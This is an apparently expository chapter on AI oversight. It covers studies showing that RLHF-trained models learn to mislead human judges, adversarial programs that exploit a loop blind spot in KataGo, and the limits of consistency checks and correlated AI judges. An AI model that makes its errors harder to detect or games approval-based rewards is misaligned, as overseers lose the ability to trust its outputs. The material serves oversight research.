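The system's errors have fallen from 100 to 25, but the reviewers' detection rate has also fallen, from 80% to 20%, even though they work as well as ever. They can easily misjudge the progress because the errors they find have fallen from 80 to five, a drop of 94%, when the real drop is 75%. If they assume they still catch four errors in five, they will estimate that the system has about six errors, when it has 25.

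The hidden share of errors grows only if hidden errors disappear more slowly than visible ones. If each round multiplies the visible errors by *v* and the hidden ones by *h*, the ratio of hidden to visible errors changes by a factor of *h*/*v*. In the table, *h* is 1 and *v* is 0.5, so the ratio doubles each round. If correcting visible errors taught the system something general that removed hidden ones at the same rate, the hidden share would stay at 20%.

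The outcome could also be worse than the table shows. A system rewarded for outputs without visible errors can earn the reward by being right or by making its errors harder to see. Suppose a fifth of the errors that disappear from view are hidden rather than fixed. After four rounds, there are 35 hidden errors and five visible ones, 40 in all. If all of the errors that disappeared were hidden, the system would still make 100 errors, and reviewers would see the same fall from 80 to five.

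### Training on human approval

The best-known experiment on whether this happens is now mainly of historical interest, because its models were tiny by today's standards. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to imitate their judgments, and the first model then trains to score well with the second. The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes per answer and ten per program, and compared their verdicts with the correct ones.

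The study used two kinds of reward for the questions, one based on judgments of similar answers and the other on general preferences between chatbot replies. Programs earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests. The last two columns show how often people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | Rise in approval | Before training | After training |
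|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, people misjudged 58.5% of the answers after training, which is worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so they weren't making less effort.

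Wen and colleagues calculated the rates in the last two columns only for tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training. The selection in the first version of the toy case can't explain the rise, because removing some visible errors doesn't make the rest harder to see. The model's errors on the same tasks had become more convincing. Before training, it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. Its wrong programs, which had usually failed the first test a person wrote, could now pass all the tests that person wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common slips people look for.

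Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the question task. The code cut each passage to less than a tenth of its typical length, so in 86–88% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage at all. Training could therefore do little to make the model's answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the model learned to give the same letter about 98% of the time.

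They then used a newer model, gave both models the whole passage and had the first one reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. But they tested only the general reward and didn't repeat the human study. For programs, they found that the code cut off about a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain the programming model to see how much this mattered.

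The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that the flaws in the reward were deliberate. That is a reasonable defense of the reward model, since real judges often can't read everything. It is a weaker defense of hiding the passage from the model being trained, because in scalable oversight the system can usually find the right answer and the judge has trouble checking it. Chandna and colleagues didn't test that case either, since they showed the whole passage to both models or withheld most of it from one and all of it from the other. The programming task comes closer, because most of the problem descriptions were complete and the reward checked only part of what mattered. It is the more relevant of the 2024 study's remaining evidence, but it comes from one small model and ten student judges.

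Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether the answer was actually correct. Those models improved at the task, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Together with the rerun, this suggests that training hides errors when the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and that better-informed judges can prevent much of the harm.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that, under certain conditions, training a system on feedback from judges who see only part of what it does is guaranteed to make the system appear to perform better than it does, spend effort on impressing the judges, or both. If the developer knows exactly what the judges can't see, the feedback is sometimes enough to work out what the judges really want, but in other realistic cases no amount of feedback is enough.

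Trying to repair an error can make it harder to detect, as in the toy case. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams et al. (2025) trained models on users' approval and then tried to stop the resulting manipulation. Their fixes helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

People may not notice from experience that a system's errors have become harder to see, because a hidden error gives them no reason to trust the system less. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with AI assistants that had different records of being helpful. When participants learned after each conversation who had been right, they came to rely more on some assistants than on others. Without that feedback, their reliance didn't change systematically however many conversations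 they had, and the assistants ended up just as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones. Some direct comparisons between the experiments with and without feedback were too uncertain to confirm the difference. Still, reviewers who find fewer errors over time probably can't tell from this alone whether the system has improved or its errors have become harder to see. To find out, they need at least a sample of outputs whose correct answers they can learn independently.

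## Superhuman Go programs that weaker players can beat

Every game of Go ends in a win or a loss, so a weaker player who claims to have found a stronger player's mistakes can prove it by winning. Overseers often lack this kind of ground truth in other tasks. Researchers have beaten a program far better than any human this way, although they needed another program to find the mistake.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. Counting liberties is one of the first things a beginner learns. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. KataGo then searches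 possible continuations, and each position it examines counts as one "visit." More visits make it stronger but slower.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimates that the 2022 version of KataGo was better than any human when it used more than 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its estimated Elo rating was about 650 points above the best human's, so it should win about 98% of games against that player. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

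### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, which they call an adversary, against a copy of KataGo that didn't learn from its losses. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with random moves, so a strong opponent would have beaten it every time and taught it little. The researchers therefore began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary was winning often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more before each move.

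The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A game ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass too early. The adversary still had a few stones in KataGo's territory, and under the rules used, which KataGo had also trained on, those stones kept the territory from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

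The trick stopped working once KataGo was given as few as 32 visits, and the researchers blocked it completely by preventing KataGo from passing while the result could still change. But the repaired program then couldn't pass in positions where passing was the right choice because any move would lose stones. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, and it beat the repaired KataGo but not the original.

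Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, and it found a more serious weakness. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the repaired version at 4,096 visits. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3% at the same setting and 72% at ten million visits. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo's network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later put the figure at 10% in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

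The adversary is bad at Go, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, which ranked it at about novice level.

Skill is transitive if player A can be expected to beat player C whenever A beats B and B beats C. Rock-paper-scissors isn't transitive, but earlier research had argued that games like Go become more so as players improve. Elo ratings rely on transitivity because they give each player a single number. Any rating low enough to fit the adversary's losses to novices would give it almost no chance against KataGo. A capability gap measured in Elo predicts results against ordinary opponents, but the prediction can be badly wrong for an opponent that has specialized in one program's weakness.

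People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading programs.

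### The circular group

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a closed loop around a few of the adversary's stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the loop from the outside and captures the whole group. According to the team's analysis, someone who had played for only a few months might see the danger in time. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. An overseer who used that estimate to decide which games to check would have skipped these.

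David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that information moves through the network roughly as if it were traveling along the group. When the group forms a loop, the information comes back around, and the network would fail to detect the repetition, count the same liberties several times, and rate the group as very safe. This is a hypothesis, but there is good evidence that the loop itself causes the error. Tseng and colleagues built a position on an 11-by-11 board that Black was winning. Their own Go program, at 512 visits, estimated White's chance of winning at 80%. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell below 2%.

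Loops like this are rare in normal games, so KataGo's training included few of them. Self-play probably made this worse. Both sides use the same network, so when it wrongly rates White's loop as safe, Black has no apparent reason to attack it. The loop survives, and the game seems to confirm the mistake. An idealized form of self-play converges on a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training can settle on one that works only against players who misjudge the same positions.

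Tseng and colleagues followed two of their own programs through self-play training, and both became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they got stronger. They consider self-play a likely cause, but all the programs they tested had learned mainly that way, so they had no other training method to compare it with.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary trained against deeper searches set traps further ahead. Its captures came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's fatal mistake, compared with 6.4 for a less trained adversary. The researchers also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at one million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

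### Three attempts at a repair

A commenter on the online essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had just one or two bugs that more training could remove, or whether someone could always train an adversary with a new exploit. Tseng and colleagues tested this on programs repaired in three ways: training on known loop positions, repeated rounds of attack and defense, and a different kind of neural network. The table shows how new adversaries did against each. The last column compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with the compute used to train the program it attacked.

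| Program attacked | Type of attack | Visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
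| After nine rounds | Loop, by a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, by a separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New network design | Loop | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

KataGo's developers had started training it on known loop positions in December 2022. Wu picked the positions by hand, and about one self-play game in 1,250 began from one of them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games, even with KataGo at just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated program, the adversary won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

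This pattern repeated in February 2024, when the developers added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network to training. Against the May 2024 network, the loop attack's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But Tseng and colleagues needed 293 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics chip often used for AI, to turn an older adversary into one that beat the new network, compared with about 41,500 days to train the network itself.

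In the gift attack, which doesn't involve loops, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, apparently because it predicts that it can capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so KataGo loses a large area. It makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. More search largely defeats the attack, and Pelrine couldn't make it work at 256 visits or more.

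In the rounds of attack and defense, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. At 256 visits, each new defender quickly learned to win over 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. The final defender was only slightly weaker at ordinary Go.

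The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against anything above a shallow search, so the defence could easily have been mistaken for a success. But the ninth attacker, which trained for longer than the eighth, beat every earlier defender. Tseng and colleagues think the weaker attackers had got stuck. They also trained an attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. As the table shows, it usually beat the final defender at 512 visits but hardly ever at 4,096, so the nine rounds gave partial protection.

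The last repair replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. If the blind spot came from counting liberties locally, the new design might remove it. Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch. It reached the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players, but it still misjudged loops. The original adversary, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536. The relative amount of computing in the table is high mainly because the program took little computing to train. Retraining the adversary took even less.

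Both of the commenter's possibilities were partly right. Most of the successful attacks used the same basic weakness, but each repair covered only the forms of it that the program had been trained on. The shape of the loop, its position and the stones inside it changed from one attack to the next. These differences hardly matter to a person, because capturing the small group inside the loop before losing the loop itself works every time. An amateur can do this practically every time, but KataGo hadn't learned the general idea from thousands of examples.

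### Since 2024

The win rates above don't describe today's KataGo, which has changed a great deal. In May 2024 its developers began releasing a larger and stronger type of network, which Tseng and colleagues didn't test. Public training was still going on in mid-2025, according to KataGo's news page. Tseng and colleagues mention a program from another team that combines convolutional and transformer layers. It handled loop positions better than an ordinary network, but not perfectly.

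The Elo estimates may also overstate the gap in ordinary play. In 2026 the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo 2–1 with a handicap of only two stones, apparently without using an exploit of this kind.

Searching for weaknesses may also come to require less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a program plays badly and doesn't need to train an opponent first. If this worked well in Go, it would remove most of the computation needed for the attacks described here.

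### What it took to find the weakness

Wang and colleagues had a frozen copy of KataGo, unlimited queries, a clear result at the end of each game, and a lot of computing power. Overseers of other kinds of systems may not have all of these.

The frozen copy mattered because the adversary's skill was largely specific to the program it trained against. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. After the researchers retrained it to beat the May 2023 version of KataGo, its win rate against the 2022 version fell from 97% to 56%. An overseer whose system changes every few weeks would have to keep repeating the search. Pelrine's version of the attack transferred better, probably because he had learned the general idea and could adapt it to a new opponent.

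The adversary had unlimited queries, so it could play about a million training games and query KataGo's network throughout each one. KataGo's developers had also published the earlier versions that the adversary needed for practice. Outsiders studying a commercial AI model usually don't have unlimited queries or access to earlier versions, although the company's own overseers could have both.

Go games end in a clear win or loss, which helped the search find real weaknesses, but even in Go the scoring took some care. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging many games until they reached the move limit. The training program then scored the unfinished board, so the adversary might have been able to win from positions it would have lost in a completed game. At one point, 59% of games ended this way. Counting these games as losses reduced the share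 to 22%, and the researchers then stopped the stalling by penalizing it more heavily than any ordinary loss. A research report or medical recommendation may have no final score, and an automated search could easily end up finding flaws in the scoring instead of flaws in the system.

Training the main adversary took about six GPU-years on V100s. It made little progress against KataGo with search for the first few hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked. A team with a smaller budget might have given up and concluded that KataGo had no such weakness. A failed search is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe, unless the searchers know how much effort a successful one would take.

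Wang and colleagues learned about KataGo's weakness with loops only after training the adversary. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo for years, yet the team knew of nobody who had exploited it this way. The researchers were sure that KataGo had weaknesses, since perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go, but they didn't know where to look. One of them had built a board position by hand that a person can win by following a simple rule, and KataGo, playing against itself, lost it 40% of the time. This persuaded the team that a search was worthwhile, although the position looked nothing like a real game. They also tried simple strategies of their own, such as playing around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, but these almost never beat the repaired program.

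### A beginner's reasoning that KataGo didn't apply

KataGo is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a very capable system applies any reasoning its observer could. The argument that such a system makes no error its observer can predict depends on this assumption. A beginner can count a loop's liberties correctly, but KataGo, which is far better at almost everything else in Go, failed to do so even with time to examine a billion positions. Its search could have played out the capture move by move, but the network that guides the search had already rated the group as safe.

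Anyone who has studied the adversary's games can now predict a whole class of KataGo's mistakes. Before 2022, amateurs could have recognized the danger in a loop of stones, but they didn't know that KataGo couldn't. The adversary showed that they can trust their own judgment about loops. In an ordinary game, an amateur who suspects a blunder is still probably wrong, as with chess engines.

An overseer would also need to know when to step in. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if an all-knowing observer could never get a much better result by handing some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. None of the repaired programs met this standard, because an amateur asked at the right moment would have saved the loop. But in this definition the all-knowing observer chooses the moment. A real overseer would have to notice the loop without being told, while watching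 hundreds of moves, nearly all of them better than the overseer's own.

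## Finding errors without knowing the right answer

The researchers who attacked KataGo could tell from the result of each game whether they had found a real mistake. An overseer reading a ten-year forecast or a legal opinion has no such result, but can still look for two signs of error without knowing the right answer. A system that contradicts itself must be wrong somewhere. When two systems give different answers to the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong.

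### Contradictions and sure-win bets

A consistency check tests whether a system's answers contradict one another. If they do, at least one answer is wrong, though the check doesn't show which. For probabilities, these checks are closely related to arbitrage, which means combining bets to make a profit whatever happens. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated probabilities as the prices of bets, and in 1937 he proved that a set of probabilities is free of contradictions exactly when no such combination exists.

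Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, describe a language model that forecast a share's next-day return. It gave a 40% chance to a range just below zero, 38.33% to a range just above zero, and 81.67% to the two ranges combined. The first two figures add up to 78.33%. Suppose each probability is the price of a contract that pays $1 if the return lands in that range. A bettor buys the first two contracts for a total of 78.33 cents and sells the third for 81.67 cents. If the return lands in either range, one of the bettor's contracts pays a dollar, which covers the dollar owed on the third. Otherwise no contract pays. The bettor keeps 3.34 cents either way.

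The bettor doesn't need to know anything about shares, just as investors in Palm and 3Com only needed to multiply by 1.5. The bettor can also collect the money without finding out which figure is wrong. An overseer who wants to use the 40% forecast is in a worse position, because they still don't know whether it is too low or the 81.67% is too high.

Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest certain profit per dollar of bets. In the example, the bettor has three one-dollar contracts, so the profit is 1.11 cents per dollar. The same number is the size of the smallest correction that makes the probabilities add up, which raises the first two by 1.11 points each and lowers the third by 1.11 points.

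The researchers asked 15 recent models 14 overlapping questions about the next day's return, for 100 combinations of share and date, with each question in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit from contradictions between a model's answers ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The contradictions were mostly not random, since GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repeats 95% of the time. They grew when the researchers added an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70%. But they almost disappeared when GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one message. An overseer looking for contradictions should therefore ask related questions separately, so that the system can't adjust its answers to fit together.

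### Chess positions, forecasts and bail decisions

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies the same idea to tasks where the answers aren't all probabilities. Each check needs a rule that the right answers to related questions must satisfy. For example, rotating a chess position doesn't change who is winning if there are no pawns and castling is no longer possible.

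They tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), and they had it examine 400 positions for each rating. None of the changes below should noticeably affect the rating, once it is expressed from the same player's point of view.

| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
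|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. That move let White force checkmate, and once it was played, Leela's estimate fell to zero. Even an amateur can be sure there is a mistake here, because the check only compares two of the engine's own ratings. This kind of check has almost no false alarms, but it misses any mistake that the engine makes in both positions.

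These failures are rare, and they become rarer as the engine improves. Giving Leela eight times as much search reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that searched for bad cases found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling, so an overseer of a strong system may need automated search here too.

Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 as forecasters, though both models are now long out of date. GPT-3.5-turbo's forecasts for a question and its opposite showed large contradictions in 53% of pairs, compared with 11% for GPT-4. The hardest check used Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. Large contradictions on that check fell only from 69% to 59%. More complicated checks may therefore still reveal errors after a system has learned to pass simple ones.

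The legal tests produced some inconsistent decisions. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, using real criminal records. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the record worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact rarely changed its prediction, but when the researchers reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped.

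A failed check can also mean that the rule was wrong, for instance because rewording a fact slightly changed its meaning. This is the joint hypothesis problem again, but milder, because people can usually judge whether two sentences mean the same thing more easily than they can judge the case itself. Fluri and colleagues checked the rewordings by hand but acknowledge that they may have missed some bad ones.

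### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still wrong, for example if it is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of accuracy only if the two are correlated in practice. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten checks, measuring inconsistency on each by the profit an arbitrageur could make from the forecasts.

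If a bookmaker never changed its prices, an arbitrageur could repeat a sure-win bet forever. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from *p* to *q* earns ln(*q*/*p*) dollars if it happens and ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't. The arbitrage measure is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across a set of related questions. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *b*, it equals

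−2 ln(√(*a*(1 − *b*)) + √((1 − *a*)*b*)).

The profit is zero when *a* and *b* add up to one. Probabilities of 50% and 60% give a profit of about one cent, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they give almost six cents because the same gap counts for more near 0% or 100%.

The table shows how these profits correlate with each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. A positive correlation means that forecasters with more contradictions tended to be less accurate.

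| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to one | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| A reworded question gets the same answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The check on conditional probabilities did well on both sets of questions, but with so few forecasters, the best of ten checks could look good partly by luck. More capable models also tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. The forecasters' error rates on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the combined checks predicted accuracy only slightly better than an unrelated exam did. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between coherence and accuracy across their 15 newer models, but all their questions were about share returns,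 and some of the models may have seen the outcomes during training.

Removing a forecaster's contradictions may not make it more accurate, even if consistency and accuracy are strongly correlated. Paleka and colleagues built a program that asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its answers with the consistent ones an arbitrageur would choose. The program reduced the contradictions it targeted but didn't reliably improve accuracy or reduce other kinds.

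The arbitrageur's guaranteed profit equals a guaranteed improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score, but only in the total over all the related questions. If the model gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the program changes these to about 45% and 55%. If the event then happens, the forecast for its opposite has improved by slightly more than the forecast for the event has worsened, so the total score is better even though someone who asked only about the event has a worse answer.

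Training a model to pass such checks could therefore make its wrong answers more consistent with each other. A model that answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in 2028, when researchers can test whether consistency predicted accuracy over several years.

### What a second judge can catch

A second system can catch a mistake that the first makes consistently, as long as it doesn't make the same one. False agreement is the case in which two judges accept the same false claim, so that neither raises an objection. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and *c* the correlation between their errors. The rate of false agreement is

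FA = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *c*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)·*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

The first term is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

Suppose the first judge accepts 10% of false claims and the second accepts 5%. The last column shows how many of the second judge's errors the first judge exposes by disagreeing.

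| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Second judge's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.3 leaves almost half of the second judge's errors undetected. At 0.69, the highest value possible with these error rates, the first judge makes every mistake the second one makes, plus some of its own.

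Disagreement also doesn't show which judge is wrong. The formula works equally well for all errors on yes-or-no questions. If an overseer gets 10% of them wrong, the system gets 5% wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they disagree on about 10% of the questions, and the overseer is wrong in three quarters of those cases. As the capability gap grows, more of the disagreements come from the overseer's mistakes and fewer from the system's.

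### More capable models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

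They also simulated judges that graded other models' answers against their own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, since it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong. A judge that grades this way can't recognize that a system is more accurate than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. They therefore subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone from the observed agreement, then divided by the largest possible excess. A score of zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would. They sorted 130 models into five groups by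 accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

It is unclear why strong models fail together. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity between models on harder questions, which is weak support for the idea that strong models fail together because only the hardest questions are left. Mistakes in the answer key could also contribute, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

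Across nine judges and 39 models, judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a more accurate Llama model as 67% correct. In a separate experiment, a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes beforehand. This suggests that weaker overseers can contribute if they make different mistakes from the stronger model.

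Adding more judges helps little if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. If the average correlation between *k* judges' errors is *c*, they are worth about

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten other judges were worth 3.5 votes, and that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training didn't remove the shared errors.

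Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six votes on the same tasks. This estimate is probably too high, because the answer key was the majority opinion of 100 human annotators, so a mistake that most of them made would have counted as the right answer.

A different type of model may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. In the cases where Jev was most confident but disagreed with human raters, three language models gave the same verdict as Jev 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these verdicts may not be mistakes. Jev and the language models scored most kinds of work lower than the raters did, perhaps because the raters followed unwritten conventions.

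### How much shared error contradictions can prove

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) combines the two signs of error to measure part of it without that knowledge. It pairs claims so that exactly one in each pair is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A judge that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two judges accept both, they must have accepted the same false claim.

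They call the rate at which this happens the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower. Suppose two judges see 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The floor is then 6%, while the rate of false agreement is 10%. In the other four pairs, at least one judge accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which is consistent and so looks the same as a correct answer.

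Gorbett and colleagues prove that no better floor is possible without extra assumptions. If both judges accept "smaller" and reject "larger," they could both be right or both be wrong, and no analysis of their answers can show which.

The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. They obtained each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples to detect from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The table shows how much of the false agreement the floor certified on the four datasets where such pairs were available. "Adjusted" means the researchers raised the threshold for a "Yes" until the model accepted as many claims as its probe did.

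| Dataset | "Yes" answers | "Yes" answers, adjusted | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts | 98% | 78% | 77% |
| Questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Whether one text implies another | 71% | 30% | 21% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 85% | 45% | 34% |

The first column looks impressive mainly because many models said "Yes" too readily and so often accepted both claims. With that bias removed, most of the shared error on three of the four datasets produced no contradiction common to both judges. The probes had learned from both claims in each pair, which made their answers more consistent. On questions about a passage, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73% of their shared errors. The floor is therefore least informative for consistent judges, which an overseer would probably prefer.

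On the three harder datasets, for the typical pair of models, 8% to 37% of what both models' adjusted answers accepted was false. The floor was only 2% to 11%, so an overseer would have been badly mistaken to infer from a low floor that shared error was rare.

The probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims because they were more accurate, not more independent. The part of this rate expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

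Gorbett and colleagues also tested the common advice to choose a judge from a different model family. They repeated the comparison with a second kind of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors, first probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of errors, second probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, second probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

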